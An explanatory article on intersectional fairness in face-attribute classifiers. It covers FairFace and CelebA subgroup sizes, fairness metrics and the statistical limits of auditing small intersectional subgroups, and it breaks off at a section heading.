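# Fairness across many overlapping demographic groups, and what the FairFace and CelebA datasets show about it

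## Protected groups, their intersections, and how a disparity is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Most of its formal definitions start from a few broad groups, such as men and women, or Black and white people. But everybody belongs to several groups at once, so a system can work equally well for men and women, and equally well for Black and white people, and still work badly for Black women. Researchers call this the problem of intersectional fairness, and they often study it in software that labels photographs of faces.

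### Classifying a face and recognising one

A face-attribute classifier assigns a label, such as "female", "smiling" or "wearing hat", to a photograph of a face. Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled. Marketers and social scientists use such classifiers to estimate who is in a set of pictures, for instance the users of a social network. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) point out in *FairFace* that if the classifier makes more mistakes on one group, researchers and marketers will overcount or undercount its members.

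Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the software turns each face into a list of numbers, computes a similarity score for the two lists, and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. The software has no built-in categories like "female". A false positive in recognition is a match between two different people, whereas in classification it is a label for an attribute the face lacks.

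People often confuse gender classification with face recognition. Two studies had found that gender classifiers did poorly on Black women, and Grother and colleagues object that writers widely cited these studies as evidence against face recognition, which neither had tested. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) makes the same complaint about the media coverage.

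Fairness research on classifiers often uses two datasets, FairFace and CelebA, and *FineFACE* (2024), a paper on a new training method, counts both among the standard benchmarks. FairFace, by Kärkkäinen and Joo, contains 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr, labeled by gender, age and race, with seven race groups of roughly equal size. CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, contains about 200,000 photographs of ten thousand celebrities. Each photograph has forty labels, such as "Male", "Smiling" and "Young", but none for race.

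### Groups and subgroups

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, gender or age, that should not lead a classifier to treat anyone worse. A single-attribute group is everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as all women. An intersectional subgroup, or subgroup for short, is everyone who shares a combination of values, such as Black women over 60. These groups overlap. A 65-year-old Black woman belongs to the groups of women, Black people and people over 60, and to every subgroup that combines them.

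The idea of studying intersections of protected groups comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that US courts which examined race and sex discrimination separately left Black women unprotected wherever their experience differed from that of white women and of Black men. In one of the cases, DeGraffenreid v General Motors, the company had hired no Black women before 1964 but had hired white women, so the court saw no sex discrimination. The court dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the company, and refused to let them combine the two claims.

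A classifier can repeat this pattern without being given race or gender labels, because the photograph itself contains that information. The experiments in *FineFACE*, for example, left the protected labels out of training and used them only afterwards for an audit, which is a check of a fixed classifier's results group by group.

### The basic measures

Suppose an auditor tests a classifier that labels faces "smiling" or "not smiling" on 1,000 photographs, and half of the people in every subgroup really are smiling. The counts are invented.

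| Subgroup | Smiling faces labelled "smiling" | Unsmiling faces labelled "smiling" | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 184 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 368 of 400 (92%) |
| White men | 176 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 352 of 400 (88%) |
| Black women | 41 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Black men | 49 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 98 of 100 (98%) |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, here 90% over the whole test and 82% for Black women. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead when one of the two answers is rare. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of a classifier that always predicts no fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It will be right about almost everybody, but it is useless because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

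So researchers also look at the two kinds of error separately. The true positive rate is the share of real positives (here, smiling faces) that get the positive label. For Black women it is 41 of 50, or 82%. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that get the positive label, and for Black women that is 9 of 50, or 18%.

A disparity is a difference between groups in one of these rates. The same results can make it look small or large depending on how it is calculated, so it matters which measure a paper reports. The classifier's accuracy is 16 percentage points higher for Black men than for Black women, a ratio of about 1.2. (Kärkkäinen and Joo take the logarithm of this ratio for the most unequal pair of groups, which gives 0.18 for the table.) But the classifier gets 2% of Black men and 18% of Black women wrong, so the error rate is nine times as high for Black women.

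Demographic parity requires that every group receive the positive label at the same rate. The invented classifier meets this requirement because it labels exactly half of each subgroup "smiling". But 9 of the 50 "smiling" labels are wrong for Black women, compared with 1 of the 50 for Black men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity permits such a difference, since a decision maker can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another as long as the percentages match. They also object that the rule can forbid a perfect classifier. If the women in a set of photographs smile more often than the men, a classifier that made no mistakes would fail.

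Their alternative is equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same true positive rate and false positive rate. A perfect classifier always passes this test. They also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates.

Equalized odds can't be computed when the predicted label is itself the protected attribute, as when researchers check whether a gender classifier is fair to women. The correct label for every woman is "female", so if "female" is the positive label, the group contains no negatives and its false positive rate is undefined. Kärkkäinen and Joo therefore compare accuracy between men and women, and use equalized odds to compare races.

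Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups examined, which is 82% in the table. It leaves out any group that nobody examined. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used the measure on CelebA in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in the usual way, by minimising average error. Its accuracy on new photographs was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst of four groups.

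Those four groups were blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. Unlike the groups in the table, they are defined by the correct label as well as by gender. With "blond" as the positive label, accuracy on blond men is the true positive rate for men. Worst-group figures may therefore not be comparable between papers that define their groups differently.

To compute any of these measures, an auditor needs the classifier's label, the correct label, and the person's group for each photograph. Outsiders can therefore audit a commercial product without knowing how its classifier works. Nobody can compute a rate for Black women from CelebA's own labels, because those labels don't include race.

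### Fair to each attribute, unfair to the combinations

Adding up the rows of the invented table shows that the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly for gender and race separately, even though it makes nine times as many mistakes on Black women as on Black men. Of the 250 smiling women, 184 + 41 = 225 got the right label, a true positive rate of 90%. Of the 250 unsmiling women, 16 + 9 = 25 got the wrong label, a false positive rate of 10%. The rates are the same for men (225 of 250 and 25 of 250), White people (360 of 400 and 40 of 400), and Black people (90 of 100 and 10 of 100).

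*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the extreme case. Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of a population, and a classifier gives the positive label to all Black men and all white women, and to nobody else. Half of the men and half of the women get the label, as do half of the Black people and half of the white people, so demographic parity holds for both gender and race. Yet the rate of positive labels is 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for Black women and white men.

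Equalized odds can also hold for each gender and each race but fail in their subgroups. Suppose the correct label is a coin flip, unrelated to race or gender. Then each gender and each race has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 50%, while in every subgroup both rates are either 0% or 100%. Accuracy is still 50% in all four subgroups, because everyone in a subgroup gets the same prediction, which is right half the time. An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss this problem, and one who checked only demographic parity would miss the one in the table.

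Checking parity on one attribute at a time can miss large gaps between subgroups. Let *bm*, *bw*, *wm* and *ww* be the positive rates of four equal-sized subgroups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Parity between the genders means *bm* + *wm* = *bw* + *ww*. Parity between the races means *bm* + *bw* = *wm* + *ww*. Adding the two equations gives *bm* = *ww*, and subtracting them gives *bw* = *wm*. These conditions still allow a gap of anywhere from 0 to 100 percentage points between Black men and Black women.

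The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. In 2024, NIST published tests of six programs that estimate age from faces. Their accuracy depended on gender, region of birth and age, and on interactions among these factors.

### Why subgroups are harder than pairs of groups

With two protected attributes of two values each, checking fairness across intersections means checking all four subgroups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the protected attributes as a single list of values, so the formulas for demographic parity and equalized odds stay the same for any number of attributes. In practice, though, with many attributes there are too many subgroups to check and too few examples in each, and the categories themselves are uncertain.

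Hardt and colleagues thought they could ignore sampling error for two groups of reasonable size. A yes-or-no label, a yes-or-no prediction and two groups give only eight combinations, whose frequencies can be estimated very precisely from a sample. Every further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations and, on average, halves the number of photographs in each. If only ten of the 100 Black women in the table are over 60, one extra mistake lowers that subgroup's accuracy by ten percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues split CelebA's 162,770 training photographs by only one protected attribute and still counted just 1,387 of blond men.

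Courts have faced the same problem. In Moore v Hughes Helicopters, another case that Crenshaw discusses, the judges limited the plaintiff, Moore, to statistics on Black women. They observed that promoting only two more Black women to supervisor would have brought the number to the expected level. Crenshaw concludes that the sample was so small that Moore could not have shown discrimination even if she had proved that qualified Black women were available.

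Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. Many groups of interest leave some attributes open, as "Black women" leaves age open, and counting those brings the total to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The judge in DeGraffenreid worried that "permutation and combination" would produce a stream of new protected classes. For Kearns and colleagues, the main obstacle is computing time. The data an auditor needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, provided that a disparity counts for less when the group is small, but checking the groups one by one takes exponentially long. Somebody also has to choose which subgroups count, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, and so cannot be fair to every possible set of people.

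Someone also has to decide who belongs to each group. Kärkkäinen and Joo write that "Race is not a discrete concept", and their seven groups involved judgement calls. They treated Latino as a race, though others often treat it as an ethnicity, and they dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of them. Annotators then assigned people to groups by looking at their faces, and the 2021 version of *FairFace* acknowledges that the annotators' subjectivity is a potential drawback. Random errors in group labels make a disparity look smaller than it is. If annotators had swapped one in ten of the Black women in the table with Black men, picked at random, the recorded accuracies would be about 83.6% and 96.4%, and the gap would shrink from 16 points to 12.8 without any change in the classifier.

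## What FairFace and CelebA contain, and how they were labelled

Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to measure and reduce racial bias in face classifiers. Liu and colleagues made CelebA to train a system that recognises facial attributes, and fairness researchers adopted it later. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 16 of them used CelebA. Nine datasets were used in ten or more articles, and CelebA was the only one of these that was a collection of photographs.

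### Collecting and labelling FairFace

Many older face datasets consist of photographs of politicians and celebrities. Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted to avoid such photographs in FairFace, because politicians may be older than most people and actors better-looking, and professional photographers usually take their pictures. They also distrusted web searches, since a query like "Asian boy" may return only stereotypical faces. So they started from YFCC-100M, a large public collection of Flickr images, and added some faces from Twitter and online newspapers.

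The FairFace researchers first labelled 7,125 faces from photographs picked at random from the whole Flickr collection. They used these labels to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs, then adjusted how many images they took from each country so that white faces would not dominate. They stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces from those places.

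Race in FairFace is probably correlated with where the photograph was taken. A Black or Asian person photographed in the United States could enter the dataset only in the early rounds of collection, so most of the white faces may come from Europe and the United States and most of the others from elsewhere. If photographs from different countries also differ in camera quality or setting, those differences could explain part of a measured gap between races.

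Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then judged the race, gender and age band of each face. If at least two of them agreed, their answer became the label. If all three disagreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the photograph to three new workers, and discarded it if these disagreed too. Because there were only two gender labels, at least two of the three workers always agreed on gender, so a face could be discarded only when workers disagreed about its race or age. The rule removed the faces that people found hardest to classify, which may make FairFace slightly easier to classify than a random set of Flickr faces.

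The labels were still noisy after this, so Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on them, ran it on the same photographs, and re-checked by hand every image where the model and the workers disagreed. This catches isolated mistakes well, but it is worse at catching mistakes that workers make consistently, because a model trained on those mistakes tends to repeat them, leaving no disagreement to prompt a re-check.

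Kärkkäinen and Joo based the seven race groups on the US Census Bureau's categories, but separated out Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people on the grounds that "they look clearly distinct". Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* lists nine age bands: 0–2, 3–9, six ten-year bands from 10–19 to 60–69, and "more than 70".

Nobody asked the people in the pictures how old they were or how they would describe themselves. For this reason, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which uses FairFace in an age classification experiment, calls the faces "black-annotated" and "white-annotated" instead of Black and white.

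### Why the labels record race and not only skin colour

Some earlier datasets recorded skin colour instead of race. A computer can measure skin colour without human judgement, but Kärkkäinen and Joo argue that it is a poor substitute for race. The measurement depends heavily on lighting, which varies a lot in everyday photographs. Skin colour also varies widely within each race, and even in the same person over time.

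The FairFace paper objects to using skin colour as a substitute for race, mainly because skin colour runs along a single scale from light to dark, while race involves many features. The paper measures skin colour in the dataset with the individual typology angle, a standard score, and finds that it does not separate white faces from East Asian ones. An audit by skin colour alone would merge these two groups and miss any difference in a classifier's results for them.

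This is a good argument for recording race as well as skin colour, though it doesn't make the race labels more reliable. For some questions skin colour is the better variable: if a classifier fails because dark skin comes out underexposed in a photograph, race is only a rough proxy for the cause. Kärkkäinen and Joo kept the skin-colour measurements as a supplement.

### Counting FairFace's subgroups

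A full intersection specifies a race, an age band and a gender, so FairFace has 7 × 9 × 2 = 126 of them. To count the groups that leave something open as well, such as Black women of any age, give each attribute one extra value, "any", which makes 8 × 10 × 3 = 240 combinations. One of them is "any race, any age, any gender", which is everybody, so 239 groups remain. They consist of 18 single-attribute groups, 95 groups that combine two attributes, and the 126 full intersections. (The figure of 59,049 for ten yes-or-no attributes did include the group of everybody.)

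Kärkkäinen and Joo have released only a training split of 86,744 photographs and a validation split of 10,954, which is for checking a model on faces it has not learned from. That leaves about 10,800 of the 108,501 unreleased. Outside researchers therefore often test on the validation split, and some call it the test set. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, do so, and give these counts:

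| Race group | Women, training | Men, training | Women, validation | Men, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,826 | 8,701 | 963 | 1,122 |
| Latino | 6,715 | 6,652 | 830 | 793 |
| Indian | 5,909 | 6,410 | 763 | 753 |
| East Asian | 6,141 | 6,146 | 773 | 777 |
| Black | 6,137 | 6,096 | 757 | 799 |
| Southeast Asian | 5,183 | 5,612 | 680 | 735 |
| Middle Eastern | 2,847 | 6,369 | 396 | 813 |

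FairFace's race groups are only roughly equal in size, with 16,527 white faces in the training split and 9,216 Middle Eastern ones. The differences are larger when the groups are also divided by gender. Most of the races divide about evenly into women and men, but only 31% of the Middle Eastern faces are women, so there are three times as many white men as Middle Eastern women. Krishnan and colleagues nevertheless describe this training split as balanced by gender and race.

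Age is much more uneven, even though the FairFace paper's title includes "Balanced Race, Gender, and Age". Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted the training photographs in all 126 subgroups of race, gender and age. There are 25,598 faces aged 20 to 29 and only 842 over 70. The largest subgroup, white women aged 20 to 29, has 2,972 photographs, and the smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22. An even split would give each subgroup about 688.

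Balancing FairFace by race does not balance it across combinations of race, gender and age. It makes the seven racial totals equal, but each total is a sum over 18 subgroups (nine age bands for each gender), which can still be as unequal as they are in the source photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo adjusted their sampling for race and left the ages as they occurred on Flickr. They quote an earlier paper's remark that it is "infeasible to balance across all possible co-occurrences" of attributes, and add that only a laboratory could do it.

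Researchers can make the subgroups more equal in size by discarding photographs. Krug and Stober used at most 640 from each subgroup, which cut the ratio between the largest and the smallest from 135 to 29, but the smallest still had 22. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested commercial services on 7,476 adult faces, with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group. Dividing these equally among all combinations of race, gender and the six adult age bands would require 89 faces for each combination. That is four times the number of Middle Eastern women over 70 in the training split, so they presumably merged some of the age bands.

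The validation split is about an eighth the size of the training split. If its mix of ages is similar, it contains about three Middle Eastern women over 70.

*CIFA* (2026), which presents a method for finding hidden subgroups, also sorts FairFace images into low, medium and high levels of brightness and of sharpness. Combining these levels with all 126 intersections would give 1,134 subgroups, averaging 76 training photographs each.

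### What CelebA's labels record

Liu and colleagues report that CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, which they selected from an older collection called CelebFaces. Of its forty yes-or-no labels, only "Male" and "Young" are demographic in the usual sense, and the rest describe things like hair, make-up, facial features and expression. CelebA has no race label, so Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled samples of 3,000 faces themselves when they compared FairFace with datasets of this kind. They found that most face datasets, especially those of celebrities and politicians, contained too many white faces.

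CelebA is also imbalanced by gender. *CAT* (2022), a paper on making attribute classifiers fairer, counts 94,509 photographs of women and 68,261 of men in the training split.

Much less is known about how CelebA was labelled than about how FairFace was. Liu and colleagues write only that "a professional labeling company" supplied the labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), which checks how many of the labels are wrong, criticizes the lack of any further description. *Fairness GAN* (2018) adds, quoting another paper, that 50 paid men and women from mainland China, aged 20 to 30, did the work over three months.

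Forty labels for each of 202,599 photographs come to 8.1 million labels. If only one person judged each label, the annotators averaged about 160,000 labels each, or roughly 2,500 every working day. Neither description says how many people judged each photograph or how disagreements were resolved. These omissions matter more for "Young", "Attractive" and "Chubby", which are matters of opinion, than for "Wearing Hat". People in their twenties and people in their sixties, for example, may well disagree about who is "Young".

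*Fairness GAN* also partly works around the missing race label. The researchers rated one photograph of each celebrity on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types from very light to very dark. They merged the six types into a lighter and a darker half and copied the result to that person's other photographs. This stops a change of lighting from moving someone between groups, but if the rated photograph is misleading, all of that person's photographs get the wrong label.

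Liu and colleagues divided CelebA by person, with about 8,000 celebrities for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. (*ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers robust across groups, describes the division as random, but only as a guess.) No celebrity appears in two splits, so a model can't do well on the test by memorising faces from the training set. But the nearly 20,000 test photographs show only about 1,000 people, so a subgroup with 180 photographs may contain far fewer than 180 people.

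### Making subgroups out of CelebA's attributes

CelebA's "Male" and "Young" attributes together give only four full intersections. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) uses these four, which are CelebA's closest equivalent to FairFace's age-and-gender subgroups. Crossing all forty attributes would give 2⁴⁰ combinations, more than a trillion, but CelebA has only about 200,000 photographs. In practice, researchers pick one or two other attributes and cross them with "Male".

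The table shows the effect of this on the training split. The "Blond Hair" counts come from *ExMap*. The other counts are approximate, calculated from figures in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, which reports how many photographs have each trait and what percentage of those show men.

| Trait crossed with "Male" | Women with it | Women without it | Men with it | Men without it |
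|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond Hair | 22,880 | 71,629 | 1,387 | 66,874 |
| Eyeglasses | 2,170 | 92,340 | 8,360 | 59,900 |
| Chubby | 1,160 | 93,350 | 8,230 | 60,030 |
| Bald | 14 | 94,500 | 3,700 | 64,560 |

Hair colour is a popular choice of label to predict because it differs so much by gender in these photographs, where 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model that uses gender to predict hair colour will do well on average and badly on blond men, so comparing accuracy across combinations of hair colour and gender is a good test of whether a classifier relies on a misleading clue. But gender is the only protected attribute in this test, so it can't be used to check whether a classifier that is fair on two protected attributes separately is unfair to combinations of them.

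The subgroup sizes also differ between papers that use CelebA, which is another reason to be careful when comparing their worst-group accuracies. *HSFM* (2026), which proposes a training method, uses one version of the dataset that cuts the non-blond men from 66,874 to 11,841. A second version has 5,000 blond women and 5,000 non-blond men, but only 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women.

"Chubby" comes closer to a second protected attribute, since people do face discrimination for their weight. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) treats "Chubby", "Eyeglasses" and "Male" as protected attributes, and reports results for the 12 subgroups that combine two of them. The paper explains that it uses these three because they are only weakly related, compared with other sets of three. Even so, men make up 88% of the faces labelled "Chubby" and 79% of those labelled "Eyeglasses".

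*MIFair* (2026), another paper on fairness methods, also crosses "Chubby" with "Male" and reports "hundreds of times" as many women without the "Chubby" label as with it. The counts in *SwordBench* imply a ratio of about 80 to 1. That is still a severe imbalance, but the 1,160 photographs of women labelled "Chubby" are enough to train and test on, whereas the 14 of bald women are too few.

Some researchers leave out rare traits to avoid intersections with almost no photographs. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), for instance, follows an earlier paper in dropping attributes like "Bald" that apply to fewer than 5% of the photographs. This rule depends only on how common each trait is overall, so some almost empty intersections can remain. "5 o'Clock Shadow" applies to 18,177 of the training photographs (11%), well above the cutoff, but only about 16 of them show women.

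Using equal numbers of women and men doesn't solve the problem either. *CAT* reports trying a training set with 68,261 photographs of each gender and finding that the other attributes were still unevenly spread between women and men. Balancing the set by discarding photographs of women leaves the number of blond men at 1,387.

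## How small subgroups limit what any measurement can show

A test set is only a sample. If an auditor had collected a different 20 photographs of Middle Eastern women over 60, the classifier would probably have got a different number right. The auditor wants to know the true accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar photographs, and a test score from so few photographs is a poor estimate of it.

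### The uncertainty in one subgroup's accuracy

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy. For a measured accuracy *p* on *n* photographs, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many photographs.

A 95% interval is a range that should contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. People often calculate it as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this method works badly for small groups with high accuracy. For 18 correct labels out of 20, it gives a range from 77% to 103%. For 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero, so the range is exactly 100%, even though 20 photographs can't prove that a classifier is perfect.

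The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, where each candidate accuracy supplies its own standard error. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

When a classifier gets 20 out of 20 images right, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 84% to 100%. The table gives the interval for a classifier that scores 90% on groups of different sizes.

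| Photographs | Correct labels | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 6.7 points | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| 50 | 45 | 4.2 points | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 500 | 450 | 1.3 points | 87.1% to 92.3% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 0.5 points | 88.9% to 91.0% |

FairFace's validation split has enough photographs to measure a classifier's accuracy to within a few percentage points for each combination of race and gender. But it has only about three photographs of Middle Eastern women over 70. If a classifier labelled all three correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group would still run from 44% to 100%.

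The gap between two groups' scores is less certain than either score alone, because it includes sampling error from both groups. For the invented smile classifier, the 16-point gap between Black men and Black women has a standard error of 4.1 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 24 points. True positive rates are even less certain, since the rate for Black women is based on only the 50 who were smiling.

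These formulas also assume that the photographs are independent, which is doubtful for CelebA because it has many photographs of each celebrity. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, had the same problem with a speech recognition dataset of 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interacted, meaning that their separate effects on error rates did not simply add together. When they first averaged the error rates for each speaker, that evidence disappeared.

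### Why the worst of many subgroups looks bad

Suppose a classifier is perfectly fair, with a true accuracy of 94% in each of the 126 subgroups formed by FairFace's full intersections. If an auditor tests it on 30 photographs from each subgroup and errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one subgroup scores 80% or lower.

A subgroup scores 80% or lower when six or more of its 30 labels are wrong. The chance of exactly *k* mistakes is C(30, *k*) × 0.06^*k* × 0.94^(30 − *k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* photographs from 30. Adding this up for zero to five mistakes gives 0.99205, so any one subgroup has only a 0.8% chance of scoring 80% or lower. But the chance that all 126 subgroups score above 80% is 0.99205¹²⁶ = 0.37, so the chance that at least one scores 80% or lower is about 63%.

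The best subgroup's score is misleading too. Each subgroup has a 16% chance of a perfect score, so about 20 of the 126 will score 100%. In 63% of such audits, the gap between the best and worst subgroups will be 20 points or more, although the true gap is zero. If the auditor sorted the same 3,780 photographs into seven groups of 540, the lowest score would usually be 92% or 93%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated this effect both with and without real differences between groups. They split 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups and tried six measures of disparity, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a classifier is more unequal by language than by age only because there are more languages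 than age bands.

Lum and colleagues could calculate the error exactly for one of the measures, the variance of scores between groups. On average, the measured variance is the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so they subtract the second term. This corrects the estimate but not its confidence interval. Auditors often get intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data and recalculating the result. Each redrawn sample adds more sampling noise. In the simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after the first correction. When Lum and colleagues also subtracted the added noise, the intervals contained the true value in at least 93% of runs in all four scenarios they tried.

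A worst-group accuracy means little unless the reader knows how many groups there were and how large they were. Chance can't explain every gap, though. The 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues measured on CelebA was the lowest of only four groups, and it was more than 50 points below the average. When it's unclear whether chance explains a gap, an auditor can collect new photographs of the worst subgroup and test it again. In the example with 126 equal subgroups, we would expect the one that came last to score 94% the second time.

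### How many photographs an audit needs

The theory looks encouraging at first. Kearns and colleagues point out that with *d* yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can estimate 2^*d* averages to within an error *e* from a sample whose size is proportional to *d*/*e*². The reason is that large errors are very rare in large samples. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average over *n* photographs is off by more than *e* is at most 2exp(−2*ne*²). The chance that any of 2^*d* averages is off by that much is at most 2^*d* times as large. To keep it below 5%, the auditor needs

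*n* ≥ (*d* ln 2 + ln 40) / 2*e*².

An error of two percentage points requires about 5,500 photographs for one attribute, 13,300 for ten and 21,900 for twenty. Going from one attribute to twenty increases the number of groups from two to about a million, but requires only about four times as many photographs.

Some fairness measurements are averages over the whole sample, such as the share of all photographs that show a Black woman over 60 and have the wrong label. Suppose photographs of Black women over 60 make up 1% of the sample. If the classifier mislabels all of them, this share is 1%, and if it mislabels none, the share is zero. An auditor can't tell these cases apart using an estimate with an error of two percentage points. To find the error rate within the subgroup, the auditor has to divide the estimate by the subgroup's share of the sample, which multiplies the estimate's error by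 100.

By the same inequality, measuring accuracy to within two points in each of 1,024 equal subgroups takes 13,300 photographs per subgroup, or 13.6 million in all. That bound is conservative, but *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that any test for the largest gap needs a sample at least proportional to the number of groups. The proof applies to tests that draw people at random and don't discount small groups as Kearns and colleagues do.

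Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose testing a kind of average over the worst-treated groups instead of the single worst one. The required sample size is proportional to at most the square root of the number of groups, and for 1,024 groups that square root is 32. If the auditor can choose which groups to sample from, the required sample size does not depend on the number of groups. But the average can hide one badly treated subgroup, and finding such subgroups is often the purpose of the audit.

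Rare predictions raise the requirement further. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how small a group can be and still provide evidence of unequal treatment in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a classifier gives the negative label to 30% of people, a group of ten needs at least six negatives before the difference is statistically significant. If it gives the negative label to 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them negative. A group of 34 is too small because, if treated like everybody else, its members would all get the negative label 2.8% of the time (0.9³⁴), just above the 2.5% that a two-sided 5% test allows in each direction.

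### Minimum sizes and the burden of proof

The simplest remedy is to leave out subgroups below a certain size. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models, lets users set that size and the largest number of attributes to combine. The remaining figures are more reliable, but the audit then has no results for the people most likely to be missing from the training data too. Herlihy and colleagues show how quickly subgroups shrink as attributes are combined. Their test sample of 5,000 diabetes patients had 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of its 32 subgroups by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

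Ferrara and colleagues keep the small groups but change the method. They use the usual large-sample test only if there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption. The interval for a tiny group will be very wide, which accurately reflects how little the auditor knows about it.

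*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two rules for deciding, when intervals are wide, whether a classifier reaches a minimum accuracy in every group. The "optimist" rule passes the classifier unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum. The "pessimist" rule fails it unless the data show that every group is above the minimum. If the minimum is 85%, a subgroup with 18 correct labels out of 20 meets the optimist rule but not the pessimist rule. The optimist rule makes it easy to pass by collecting little data, while the pessimist rule gives developers a reason to collect more.

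Himmelreich and colleagues write both rules with the plain standard error. As written, even the pessimistic rule would be satisfied by a subgroup with only one photograph, if it were labelled correctly, because the standard error would be zero. A Wilson interval would prevent this.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

An auditor who tests 126 subgroups separately will raise some false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so a 5% rate becomes 0.04% for each subgroup. The table applies this correction to the earlier example, with 30 photographs per subgroup and a normal accuracy of 94%.

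| Rule | Score that raises an alarm | False alarms per audit, if all 126 are equal | Chance of catching a subgroup whose true accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25 of 30 or lower | 4.0 | 74% |
| Bonferroni | 22 of 30 or lower | 0.04 | 24% |

The correction almost eliminates false alarms, but it also misses three out of four of the subgroups whose error rate is more than three times normal. Every choice of threshold involves this trade-off, and the only way to reduce both kinds of error is to use more photographs.

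Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to allow for many overlapping groups. They calculate bounds that hold for every group simultaneously when certifying that a classifier works well enough. They allow some false flags when looking for problems, but limit their expected share, since they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate. They tried flagging on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with 6,781 people and 58 subgroups of race, gender and age. They flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%.

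Small groups remain difficult for this method. Cherian and Candès call the first version of their bounds "practically unusable" for such groups. Their revised version works over a much wider range of group sizes but gives looser bounds for the largest groups.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure of disparity that accounts for uncertainty. It counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the uncertainty interval, and counts nothing if the interval includes zero. The invented smile classifier is 8.9 points less accurate for Black women than for everyone else, with an interval of roughly 1 to 17 points, so this measure would record a disparity of about 1 point. This keeps developers from trying to correct random noise, but a low score may mean only that the auditor had too few photographs.

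### Borrowing information from related groups

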